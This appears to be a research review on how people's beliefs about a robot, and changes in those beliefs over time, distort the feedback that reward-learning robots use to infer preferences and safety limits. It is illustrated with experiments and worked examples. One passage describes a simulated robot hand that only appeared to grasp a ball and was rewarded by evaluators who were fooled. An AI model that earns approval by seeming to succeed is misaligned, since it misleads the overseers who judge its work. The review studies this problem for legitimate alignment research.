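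After two months, a worker at a bench beside a robot arm has seen it pass thousands of times without incident and can reasonably stop leaning away from it. But those passes do not show that the arm would brake if a hand got in its way, and feeling safe can then turn into complacency.

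## Why feedback depends on what a person believes about the robot

A worker who has grown complacent about a robot arm may approve movements they would stop if they knew the risk, while a nervous newcomer may stop movements that are safe. If the arm learns from this feedback, either mistake can change how it moves, because most learning methods assume that people know what the robot's movements will lead to.

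### The assumption that people know the consequences

A robot that learns from feedback has to infer what a person wants from what they approve or reject. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes methods that do this with physical corrections, treating each push on the robot as evidence of the person's reward function. Other methods use ratings, comparisons or stops. To interpret any of these signals, the robot has to assume something about what the person thought would happen.

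Researchers usually assume that a person's dynamics model, the part of their mental model that predicts what will happen after an action, matches reality. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, call this the matched-dynamics assumption and note that researchers often make it without recognising it. In their example, a person avoids a safe shortcut because they falsely believe it is dangerous. A robot that assumes the person knows the shortcut is safe may learn that they prefer long routes.

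Suppose a robot arm can bring a part straight past a worker's elbow or take a detour that adds two seconds. The worker minds a collision 100 times as much as a second of waiting, and thinks the straight path has a 5% chance of causing one. To the worker, that risk is as bad as 0.05 × 100 = 5 seconds of waiting, so the worker chooses the detour.

The true chance of a collision is only 0.1%. If the arm assumes that the worker knows this, it will conclude from the choice that the worker considers a collision more than 2,000 times as bad as a second of waiting (0.001 × 2,000 = 2). The arm therefore overestimates how much the worker minds collisions by a factor of at least 20, and it may take long detours everywhere else too.

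Underestimating the risk is a more dangerous mistake than overestimating it. If the true chance of a collision is 5% but the worker believes it is 0.1%, they will choose the straight path. The arm will infer that a collision is less than 40 times as bad as a second of waiting, and may then take risks that the worker would reject if they knew about them.

Many learning methods allow for human error by assuming that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. This helps with random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many choices. But a false belief about the robot pushes every similar choice in the same direction, so more feedback can make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

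*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes how an owner's beliefs could affect their feedback on a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. If the robot cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor, an owner who does not know about the problem may give this sensible behaviour a low rating. If the robot gets stuck in the living room and cleans it slowly, an owner who thinks the robot is designed to clean one room at a time may give it a high rating.

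### An experiment that changed what people believed about the ground

Shaheen and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect feedback in a randomised experiment with 211 people. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles to fetch a cookie without falling into holes. Participants never saw Elfie follow a route, so nothing in the game could change their beliefs about the ground.

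All participants first saw both a grassy and an icy landscape. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two for the rest of the experiment. Later, they showed each person either a safe message or a danger message, also chosen at random. The safe message said the ground was stable and the cliff edges were completely safe. The danger message said the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Neither message recommended a route, and the goal stayed the same. Before and after the message, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the edge.

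They then gave three types of feedback, in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

- **Comparisons:** they chose the better of two routes.
- **Corrections:** they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- **Stops:** they placed up to five obstacles on a route, and the game kept the route up to each obstacle and planned the rest again.

The researchers scored how much more closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground than the best routes for stable ground. They estimated how much of the message's effect on this score came through participants' ratings of the chance of slipping. The table gives the effects of the safe message compared with the danger message, in standard deviations.

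| | Grassy landscape | Icy landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on the slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback for each step of one in the slip rating | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect on feedback, through the slip rating | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect on feedback that remained | −0.475 | −0.662 |

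The indirect effect is the product of the first two rows. It is negative because the safe message made slipping seem less likely, and people who thought slipping less likely gave feedback that favoured riskier routes. Both intervals exclude zero. The indirect effect looks larger on grass, but the interval for the difference between the landscapes runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so the difference could be due to chance.

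The message changed feedback by about one standard deviation in each landscape, counting direct and indirect effects together. The slip rating accounted for a little over half of this change on grass and a third on ice.

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and stops, and they conclude that switching between types of feedback would not remove the problem. This is plausible, since someone who thinks an edge is slippery has the same reason to reject a route, redraw it or block it. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the effects were equally large, and the paper gives no separate estimate for each type.

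### What else the messages may have changed

Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, they can be confident that the messages changed people's feedback. The evidence that belief was the reason is weaker, because they measured belief but did not assign it. Among people who read the same message, a naturally cautious person may both rate slipping as likely and choose a longer route. The researchers adjusted for each person's earlier slip rating and a route drawn before the message, but this may not fully remove the problem.

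At least two things could explain the direct effect that remained. One question with five possible answers is an imprecise measure of belief, so the analysis may have counted some of the effect of belief as direct. The messages may also have changed more than beliefs about slipping. The danger message began "BE CAREFUL!" and the safe one began "Relax". Participants may have responded to the tone, or done what they thought the researchers wanted, without changing their estimate of the risk.

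The experiment was also very different from working beside a robot. It took one session of about 25 minutes, 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and nobody could get hurt. The messages gave opposite accounts of the ground, whereas a worker's misconception about a robot arm is likely to be subtler.

Participants could not see what happened on the routes they chose, whereas people who live with a robot often can. Shaheen and colleagues expect that seeing the outcomes would help, but not if a cautious person avoids finding out. A robot that learns from feedback could make this avoidance worse, because if a worker keeps stopping a robot arm on a short, safe path, the arm may learn not to take that path.

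### From mistaken feedback to a mistaken robot

Shaheen and colleagues did not train a robot on the feedback they collected. The evidence on what a robot would learn from such feedback comes mostly from simulations. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), a standard method failed to learn the right reward function from simulated users whose dynamics model was wrong. It succeeded once the researchers estimated the users' model and built it into the method.

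The harm a false belief does depends on whether it changes the person's choices. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often an agent would move in an unintended direction. Larger false beliefs led to larger errors in the inferred reward function, but the errors grew faster in some environments than others. The difference between the simulated person's actions and those of a well-informed person predicted the errors better than the size of the false belief did. For example, a worker may be quite wrong about how a robot arm detects hands but do no harm to its learning if they would choose the same paths if they knew how it worked.

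Gong and Zhang asked people to rate seven examples of how a robot behaved when fetching coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. Some participants rated a humanoid robot, and others rated a non-humanoid robot that behaved the same way. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill while holding the umbrella, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the other robot). They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83).

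A method that estimated people's beliefs along with their preferences correctly inferred that they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, while a version that assumed their beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. This is the most direct evidence that ignoring a false belief can reverse what a robot learns from people, but it comes from only 12 valid responses for each robot. The robot's appearance also changed both what people believed and what they wanted, so the two are harder to separate here than in the experiment with Elfie.

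*MAVRL* (2026) found that learning from several types of feedback at once compensated for errors in one corrupted type. This may help less if a single false belief about the robot distorts comparisons, corrections and stops in the same direction, because there may be no accurate feedback left to compensate for the rest.

If false beliefs distort feedback, people who know more about robots should give more accurate feedback. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, found weak evidence of this when 46 people in a university building rated simulated robots that assembled nuts and prepared coffee. The ratings of people with more experience of robots agreed more often with a reward function learned from expert demonstrations (a correlation of 0.25). Trust in robots correlated more weakly with accuracy. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with 46 people a correlation needs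 to reach about 0.29.

Fang and colleagues predicted people's five-point ratings correctly 56% of the time using personal characteristics and the robot's performance, compared with 33% using performance alone. But they split the ratings at random, so the same people's ratings appeared in both the training and the test data. The model may have learned to recognise individuals from their questionnaire answers, and could be much less accurate for new people.

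### Beliefs about what the robot can do

A person can know how slippery a road is and still misjudge how well a car will drive on it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of belief in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better if the car can drive it perfectly. If a person prefers that road because they overestimate the car's ability, training may produce a car that attempts it and goes over the edge.

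Their model of how people compare two clips of behaviour, A and B, is:

probability of choosing A = e^(α × score of A) ÷ (e^(α × score of A) + e^(α × score of B))

Here α is how consistently the person chooses the clip with the higher score. The score adds up how much better each action in the clip is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation. An earlier model calculated this score for an agent that behaves perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues instead calculate it for an agent with the level of skill the person thinks it has.

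For example, suppose two people compare a clip of a car pulling out to overtake with a clip of the same car staying behind a slow driver. Both value a successful overtake at 1, a failed one at −1 and staying behind at 0, and α is 5. One thinks the car succeeds 80% of the time, so they value overtaking at 0.6 and will prefer that clip with a probability of 95%. The other thinks it succeeds 40% of the time, so they value overtaking at −0.2 and will prefer the clip with a probability of 27%.

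Dandekar and colleagues also worked out how much harm a wrong belief can do to the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. They compare the person's belief with the one that would lead to the best policy the training could produce. This ideal belief need not be that the agent is perfect, because noisy motors or a limited learning method may keep it from ever becoming so. If the person misjudges the value of one action by δ, then

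loss in the policy's expected total reward ≤ δ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much reward counts one step later compared with now. In words, the loss is at most the size of the misjudgement multiplied by a factor that grows with how far ahead the agent plans. The factor is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If the person misjudges several actions, the largest error sets the limit. A more precise version gives less weight to errors about situations the agent rarely encounters.

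The bound applies to small problems in which the agent learns each situation separately, people compare single steps without random error, and the agent obeys every preference. A robot arm that generalises from one situation to another could also spread a mistake to situations the worker never judged.

Dandekar and colleagues trained simulated agents in a grid with cliffs. Each agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and a simulated person used a belief about that share to compare clips. The table gives the average reward each agent earned after training.

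| Random moves the person assumed | Agent with 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the person training them had correct beliefs about them. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did better when the person assumed it was perfect (3.11 compared with 1.47). The less reliable agents trained by someone who assumed they were perfect learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

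### The same driving, judged after a good or a bad video

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about a car's ability change real people's preferences. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. The first group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. The second watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no video.

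Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that could go wrong if the car executed it badly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, which left 46 people in each for analysis.

People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The Cliff's delta of 0.31 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who had seen the crash had the more cautious average would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

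The researchers used only answers that people said they were extremely confident about. This could have affected the result, because the videos may have changed which answers people felt sure of. The crash video may also have reminded people that roads are dangerous without changing their opinion of this particular car. To check, the researchers asked people which skills the car should learn and had the language model GPT-4 rate how safe the answers made the car sound. The answers were more negative after the crash video, which supports the belief explanation, but the study did not directly ask people to estimate how well the car would drive.

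A person's trust in a robot can affect what the robot learns from their feedback, even when they are judging behaviour in which nothing goes wrong. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people a representative sample of the robot's current behaviour before asking for feedback. They warn that choosing examples to hide its failures would manipulate people's judgements.

### How people change their teaching

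People's beliefs about how a robot learns also affect what they use feedback for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. They could use a mouse to give positive or negative feedback at any time, about the whole situation or a particular object.

The learning method treated each message as a judgement of what Sophie had just done. But 15 of the 18 participants sometimes rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently to tell Sophie to pick it up. The method would have credited that reward to Sophie's previous action. Many participants stopped sending messages about particular objects when they noticed that these messages had no special effect.

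Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to become less frequent as the novelty wore off, but it became more frequent over the first three quarters of the training. In interviews, participants said they had realised their feedback was helping Sophie even when she did not react immediately. The researchers conclude that people adjust their teaching as their mental model of the learner changes. They did not measure these models separately, so this explanation relies on what participants said afterwards.

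The robot's mistakes also affect how people teach. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six videos of a real robot arm making a salad. In two videos it added the right ingredient, and in the others it made a mistake, such as spilling the onion or pouring from an empty cup. One group of 32 people could either rate the arm's behaviour (good or bad) or tell it how to move, and they marked the part of the video they meant. Another 30 people wrote comments in their own words.

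When the arm made a mistake, people in the first group marked shorter parts of the video, spent longer on their feedback and more often gave instructions instead of ratings. The people who wrote comments wrote more after mistakes but did not take significantly longer to do so.

The choice between a rating and an instruction also depended on what people thought had gone wrong. When the arm put dishwasher pods in the salad, participants used simple ratings more often than for the other mistakes. One explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". Someone who thought the arm had picked up the wrong cup might have told it to move left. The arm in the videos did not learn from participants' feedback, so the study could not show how people's teaching would change as the arm improved.

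In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner behaved before. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. They saw the dog take a bad, middling or good route twice, then take the middling route. They gave feedback on every step with a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise).

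The first step of the final route was the same for everyone. People whose dog had previously taken the bad route gave this step an average score of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had taken the middling route and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the good one. People apparently praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. A robot that assumed the scores depended only on the step itself would infer that people wanted different things, although they were all teaching the same task.

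## Why the same behaviour is judged differently later, and what a learning robot can do

People training a virtual dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' study gave the same step different scores depending on how their dog had behaved before. Someone who works with a robot for months has far more history to judge it by. Their feedback is time-inconsistent if they judge the same behaviour differently at different times because of a systematic change in themselves rather than random error. A change in what they believe about the robot is enough to cause this, even if what they want has not changed.

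### A handover that goes from unsafe to acceptable

Suppose the robot arm can hand the worker a part quickly or slowly. The fast handover saves time that is worth 2 points to the worker, and a collision would cost them 50. The slow handover saves no time and carries no risk, so it counts as 0. To the worker,

value of the fast handover = 2 − 50 × believed chance of a collision

On the first day, the worker puts the chance of a collision at 10%, which makes the fast handover worth −3, and they label it unsafe. Two months later they put the chance at 1%, which makes the same handover worth +1.5, and they label it acceptable. The worker minds a collision as much as before, but their estimate of the risk has fallen below 4%, the point where the time saved equals the expected harm.

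Real answers are less consistent than this, so many learning methods use a logistic rule:

probability of approval = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−value))

The worker approves the fast handover about 5% of the time at first and about 82% of the time later. If the arm collects equal numbers of labels in the two periods and pools them, the combined approval rate is 43%, and the arm infers a value of about −0.27. By that value, the worker would seem almost indifferent, with a slight preference for the slow handover, which was not their view in either period.

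Keeping the periods apart does not solve the problem if the arm ignores the worker's beliefs. Suppose the true risk is 2% and the arm assumes that the worker knows this. It will infer that the worker values avoiding a collision at 250 points on the first day (2 − 0.02 × 250 = −3) but at only 25 points two months later, as if the worker had come to care much less about collisions.

### Which judgement is right

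At a true risk of 2%, the fast handover is worth +1, so the later label is right. At 6%, it is worth −1, so the earlier label is right, even though the worker overestimated the risk when they gave it. The worker gives the same two labels in both cases, so the arm cannot determine from the labels which one to follow.

Experience would usually keep a worker from believing that the risk of a collision is 1% per pass when it is really 6%. Suppose their starting belief is equivalent to having seen one collision in ten passes. After 90 more passes without a collision, their estimate would fall to one in a hundred. But if the risk were 6% on every pass, 90 clean passes in a row would happen only about 0.4% of the time, compared with 16% of the time if the risk were 2%.

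But a worker may count passes that do not test the risk, such as those with no hand in the way, as evidence that the robot is safe. Their later label can then be less accurate than their earlier one, even though they are more confident in it.

The first-day label also reflects how safe the worker feels, which the true risk does not. A worker who expects a collision on one pass in ten will feel unsafe at every fast handover, however rare collisions are. An arm that relied on the measured risk from the start could estimate the danger correctly and still leave the worker feeling unsafe throughout the first week.

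### Telling drift from noise and other changes

Several other changes could produce the same pair of labels. For example, a deadline could change what the worker wants without changing their beliefs. If it makes the saved time worth 6.5 points, a worker who still believes the risk is 10% will value the fast handover at 6.5 − 5 = +1.5. The table lists data that would help distinguish the explanations.

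| What may have changed | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random error) | Labels repeated minutes apart disagree as often as labels repeated months apart |
| Belief about the risk | The worker forecasts fewer collisions in the next 1,000 fast handovers |
| Wants | The forecast stays the same, but the worker chooses differently between options with stated risks |
| Alertness | Labels change during a shift and change back after a rest |
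| The robot | Logged speeds and distances differ, while the worker labels recordings of the old passes as before |

Repeated labels are especially useful for distinguishing a change in judgement from random error. In the worked example, two labels from the first day would disagree 9% of the time, two from the later period 30% of the time, and one from each period 79% of the time. With random error alone, all three figures would be the same.

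Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how consistently people rate the same robot behaviour over about half an hour. Ninety online workers rated 100 three-second clips of a robot reaching for a button, then rated the same clips again without being told they were repeats. Workers who could answer only "good" or "bad" gave the same answer 76.3% of the time. Those who used a 0-to-10 scale gave exactly the same number 25.2% of the time, but came within two points 77.7% of the time.

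Random error cannot easily explain all of this. In the good-or-bad group, people changed their answer on about 24% of clips. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, about 30% of participants would have shifted their average by more than the study's threshold of 0.05, but 33 of the 45 (73%) did. Across both groups, 74 people shifted their average, 48 of them upwards.

The robot cannot have changed, because the clips were identical. The participants may have learned what to expect of it, relaxed their standards or grown tired of the task, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations. The result shows that ratings can drift quickly, but it does not show that judgements of safety do, because the participants were watching a button-pressing robot on a screen and were not at risk.

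*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a design that would suit research on robots well. It asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session, so the study could measure how often people's answers changed both within a day and between days.

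People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. This rate combines repeated questions within and between sessions, so it doesn't separate change over time from inconsistency within a session. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of change by fitting a model to each person's answers in each session. The more time separated two sessions, the less closely their models matched, although the correlation was small (−0.12).

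Even with this much data, the reasons for the changes were unclear. Some people relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot explain the changes and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. Researchers who study a robot arm have an advantage over those who study kidney allocation, because they can measure how often the arm hits a hand, but nobody can measure who deserves a kidney.

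The way a robot collects feedback can also make people's judgements appear to change. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared prompted and unprompted feedback from people working with a robot. Unprompted feedback was scarcer but revealed more about how safe people felt. The paper suggests that a person answering a prompt may respond to the last few events, which went well, even though earlier close passes have left them feeling less safe. If a robot arm prompted a worker for feedback in the first month but waited for spontaneous complaints in the third, the labels could differ for that reason alone.

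### Little evidence beyond a few weeks

Nobody appears to have asked the same people to label the same robot behaviour as safe or unsafe repeatedly over several months. The idea that safety feedback drifts over months therefore rests on indirect evidence. People's beliefs and perceived safety change with exposure to a robot, and single-session experiments have shown that beliefs affect feedback.

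Koay and colleagues' five-week study of approach distance comes closest to a direct test. A robot that learned the participants' preferred distances would have needed to approach only about 5 centimetres closer by the end, and even that shift in preference may have been due to chance.

Participants in the museum study by Hata and colleagues often revised their first opinions of the guide robot. At first, P1 did not want the robot to speak to strangers for P1, but later found it more effective at getting people to move. P4 and P5 reported becoming more confident, but P1's and P6's confidence stayed level or fell in the third week. A designer could not safely assume that users will become more tolerant in their feedback over time.

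The shortage extends beyond robots. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on how people's interactions with AI develop over time, points out that training methods for language models account only for immediate preferences, and calls for preference datasets that cover longer periods.

### Giving more weight to recent labels

A robot can allow for possible drift by giving recent labels more weight. If the arm gives each later label four times the weight of an earlier one, it will infer that the fast handover is worth about +0.68 instead of −0.27. If the risk is 2%, the true value is +1, so the new estimate is closer. If the risk is 6%, following the worker's latest feedback leads the arm to adopt a handover that leaves them worse off.

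Recency weighting therefore assumes that people's judgements improve, or at least that people have a right to have their latest judgement followed. Keswani and colleagues discuss a method by Son and colleagues that does this, and consider such methods appropriate when the change in preference is legitimate. They also found that old data can become less useful. Among people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, a model trained on one session became less accurate over later comparisons in three of the four cases tested.

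Another approach is to compare each rating with others from around the same time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) do this with ratings that people give continuously while a learning agent plays a simulated game. They argue that people reward mere exploration at first and later expect the agent to pursue its goal. Their method turns ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, into 45 comparisons between pairs of moments. It treats ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale as equal.

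This cancels out a general change in strictness. If the worker starts to rate everything two points lower, the fast and slow handovers stay in the same order. But a changed belief about the fast handover reverses the order. The arm would learn from the first day that slow is better and from the later period that fast is better, which is the same contradiction as before.

Ji and Chen tested the method on data from 50 people who each guided agents for five or ten minutes per game. Using data from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, it trained better agents than an older method that learned from the raw ratings, and removing the short windows made the agents worse. Using data from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the older method in one of the three games.

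A version that combined the judgements of all 50 people did best overall. Pooling can cancel mistakes that differ between people but not mistakes they share, and new workers may all overestimate the same risk. Ji and Chen also support their account of shifting standards with pairs of nearly identical clips that the same person rated very differently at different times. Random error would produce such pairs too, so the pairs show that the ratings were inconsistent but not that they drifted in any direction.

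Yu and colleagues tried a different kind of window on their button-pressing robot, counting a rating as good if it was above the average of a window of 20 ratings. Robots trained this way scored about 6 points lower, on a scale from −50 to 14, than robots trained with the researchers' own filter. That filter sorts ratings into a good group and a bad group, and gives more weight to ratings that clearly belong to one group. The window did worse even though people's average ratings had shifted, perhaps because the average within a window also moves when the robot has a run of good or bad actions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address long-term changes.

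### Asking again about old examples

Prabhakar and Billard propose in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* that a robot should keep the examples it learned from and ask the user to update their labels. In their illustration, a robot tosses objects to a person, who labels each throw by how safe it seems. The robot uses these labels to learn a filter that blocks throws the person would consider unsafe. As the person becomes familiar with the robot, they relabel the same throws and the robot learns a new filter.

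Relabelling takes less effort than providing new demonstrations. It also produces the data needed to identify drift, because the behaviour is the same each time, so any change in the labels must come from the person. To save more effort, the robot would ask mainly about examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where Prabhakar and Billard expect opinions to change most.

An arm that asks only about borderline passes could miss a large change in belief. On the first day, the worker approves the fast handover only 5% of the time, so the arm would classify it as clearly unsafe, far from the boundary. It might then take a long time to detect that the worker now approves the handover 82% of the time. Mixing in a few old examples chosen at random would help guard against this and require few extra questions.

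The proposal also follows the newest label, so on its own it has the same weakness as recency weighting. But the personal filter works alongside standard safety limits. If an overconfident worker removed the extra margin they once wanted by relabelling old examples, the limits on the arm's force and speed near a person would still apply. Prabhakar and Billard only outline the design and report no experiment, so it is not known how often people would agree to relabel old examples or how many labels a safe update would need.

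### Preferences that change by a rule

If a person's preferences change in a regular way, a robot could learn the pattern. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a driver who slows down to let an aggressive car merge, becomes frustrated, and blocks the next car that tries. A method that looks for one fixed reward function would treat the blocking as noise. Their method models the driver with two reward functions, one cooperative and one competitive, and also learns what makes the driver switch between them.

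Each mode gets a score based on what has just happened, and the driver is more likely to move into the mode with the higher score. For example, if being cut off gives the competitive mode a score 1 point higher than the cooperative one, the chance that the driver becomes competitive is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The method estimates these scores from the user's answers to linked questions. The user watches an opening scene, chooses between two ways it could continue, and then chooses between two ways the chosen version could continue.

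Basu and colleagues tested this approach in simulated driving, where it learned changing preferences that a fixed reward function could not represent. Their rule suits moods better than beliefs because it assumes that the next mode depends only on the current mode and the latest experience. Each new set of questions also starts afresh with its own opening scene, so the model would keep no record of two months of clean handovers.

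A designer could add a count of past handovers to the rule, but the arm would then need data to learn from. A driver may become frustrated many times in a week, but a worker goes from novice to veteran only once, so the arm would have to learn the typical course of that change from other workers. Their beliefs may have changed at different speeds or in the opposite direction.

### Working out what the person believed

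The methods above model changes in labels but not their causes. Gong and Zhang instead jointly estimate a person's beliefs about the robot and what the person wants. In the worked example, this would mean looking for one set of wants and two beliefs that explain both labels.

The labels do not contain enough information for this on their own. Suppose the arm has enough labels to estimate the two values accurately, and knows that the time saved is worth 2 points. It can then work out that

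cost of a collision × believed risk = 5 on the first day, and 0.5 later

This shows that the risk the worker perceives has fallen tenfold, but not its level before or after the fall. The worker would behave the same way if they rated the harm at 50 and the perceived risk fell from 10% to 1%, or if they rated the harm at 10 and the risk fell from 50% to 5%. Inferring a tenfold fall also assumes that the worker's preferences haven't changed. If a deadline had made the saved time more valuable, the arm would wrongly infer that the worker had become more confident.

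The arm therefore needs at least one other kind of evidence, such as the worker's predictions about collisions or their choices between options with stated risks. Gong and Zhang's small study of a coffee-fetching robot supports joint estimation in principle, but it did not track changing beliefs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out in theory what a learner could infer if it already knew the person's beliefs. In one example, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball. Evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped the ball and gave it positive feedback. A learner that knew about this mistake could attribute the feedback to grasping, the behaviour the evaluators thought they were approving.

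In their model, a person's rating adds up the features they believe the behaviour has, each multiplied by how much they value it. For the handover, the features are the time saved and the chance of a collision. If T is the value of the saved time, C is the cost of a collision, and the arm knows both beliefs, then

- first day: T − 0.10 × C = −3
- two months later: T − 0.01 × C = 1.5

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.09 × C = 4.5, so C is 50 and T is 2, which is what the worker actually wants. The change in belief helped because, with the first line alone, the arm could not rule out a worker who puts no value on time and 30 points on a collision. Lang and Forré call this kind of leftover uncertainty "ambiguity" and show that it disappears when the behaviours a person has judged, as that person understood them, cover every combination of features that can occur.

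Once the arm has learned what the person wants, it can combine that with the measured risk. It would choose the fast handover if the risk is 2% and the slow one if it is 6%, regardless of the most recent label. An engineer could usually tell those two risks apart with a few hundred test handovers to a dummy hand.

It is difficult for the arm to know what the worker believes. If the worker's later belief is 1% but the arm takes it to be 2%, it will estimate the penalty for a collision at 56 instead of 50, which may not matter much. If it assumes the belief never changed, the two equations contradict each other. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and show that a looser model is enough if it can represent every pattern of feedback the true model could produce. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems. They assume that the person's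 values stay fixed, and they provide theory and toy examples but no experiment on people.

### Methods that treat the safety judgement as fixed

Many methods for learning what a person considers safe are designed to find one lasting answer. *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield, a component that blocks some of a robot's actions while it learns. People watch examples of the robot's behaviour, and their feedback determines how cautious the shield is. If the arm's shield were set this way in the worker's first week and never updated, it would stay as cautious as the worker wanted when they were new. If the worker kept giving feedback, the shield could adjust as their perceived safety changed, but it could also become less cautious because they had grown complacent.

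Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a similar problem for an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps someone walk. The wearer tries different gaits and labels them. The method estimates which gaits feel unsafe or uncomfortable, the "region of avoidance", and then concentrates on the others. A gait that alarmed the wearer on the first day might feel fine after a month of practice, but the method would be unlikely to try it again. Bıyık notes that extending such methods to other forms of feedback requires a reward function that does not change over time.

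*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that allows what the user considers safe to vary from moment to moment within a fixed range. The robot learns a safety limit from corrections such as "left" or "right", each of which rules out some of the possible limits. If no limit fits the corrections, the method can report that the true one lies outside the set it was searching. In user studies with two simulation games and a real arm that poured water, the method learned suitable limits from tens of corrections.

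Large drift could trigger that report, which would at least warn the designer that something was wrong, but only if the worker becomes more nervous. They will then correct the arm more often, and the new corrections may conflict with what it has learned. A worker who becomes more relaxed has nothing to correct, so the arm receives no sign that its margin is now wider than they want.

The same asymmetry affects a method with a statistical guarantee. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a robot and stop it whenever it becomes unsafe. The method records the robot's state at each stop and later raises a warning if the robot comes within a certain distance of any recorded state. This distance can be any measure of how different two states are.

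Conformal prediction sets that distance so that the system misses no more than a chosen share of future unsafe runs. If 19 old stops and one new stop come from the same source and are ranked by distance to their nearest neighbour, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 18. A threshold based on the 18th-smallest distance among the old stops therefore misses at most 10% of unsafe runs on average. This holds however few stops there are and whatever their distribution.

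The stated miss rate may not hold if the person's standard changes. The calculation needs the old and new stops to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and Feldman and colleagues explicitly assume that the set of unsafe states does not change over time. Suppose the worker stopped the arm at about 20 centimetres in the first month, and the system warns within 2 centimetres of those stops. If a near miss leads the worker to stop it at 40 centimetres instead, the arm will be far from any recorded stop when the worker intervenes. The system could miss every one of these new stops while its stated miss rate remained 10%.

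If the worker relaxes and objects only at 10 centimetres, the arm still has to pass through 20 centimetres first, so the warning sounds in time. The miss rate stays low, but the system also gives false alarms when the arm's closest approach is between 10 and 20 centimetres, and the guarantee doesn't limit these. The guarantee also covers only passes the worker objects to, so the system can meet it without warning of physically dangerous passes that the worker tolerates.

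The designer could restore the guarantee by recalibrating with recent stops, if the worker's standard has settled again. A miss rate of 10% requires at least nine stops, and 1% requires at least 99. A worker who has got used to the arm and stops it once a month would take nine months to provide nine stops, and their standard might well change again in that time.

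## Keeping trust in line with what the robot can do

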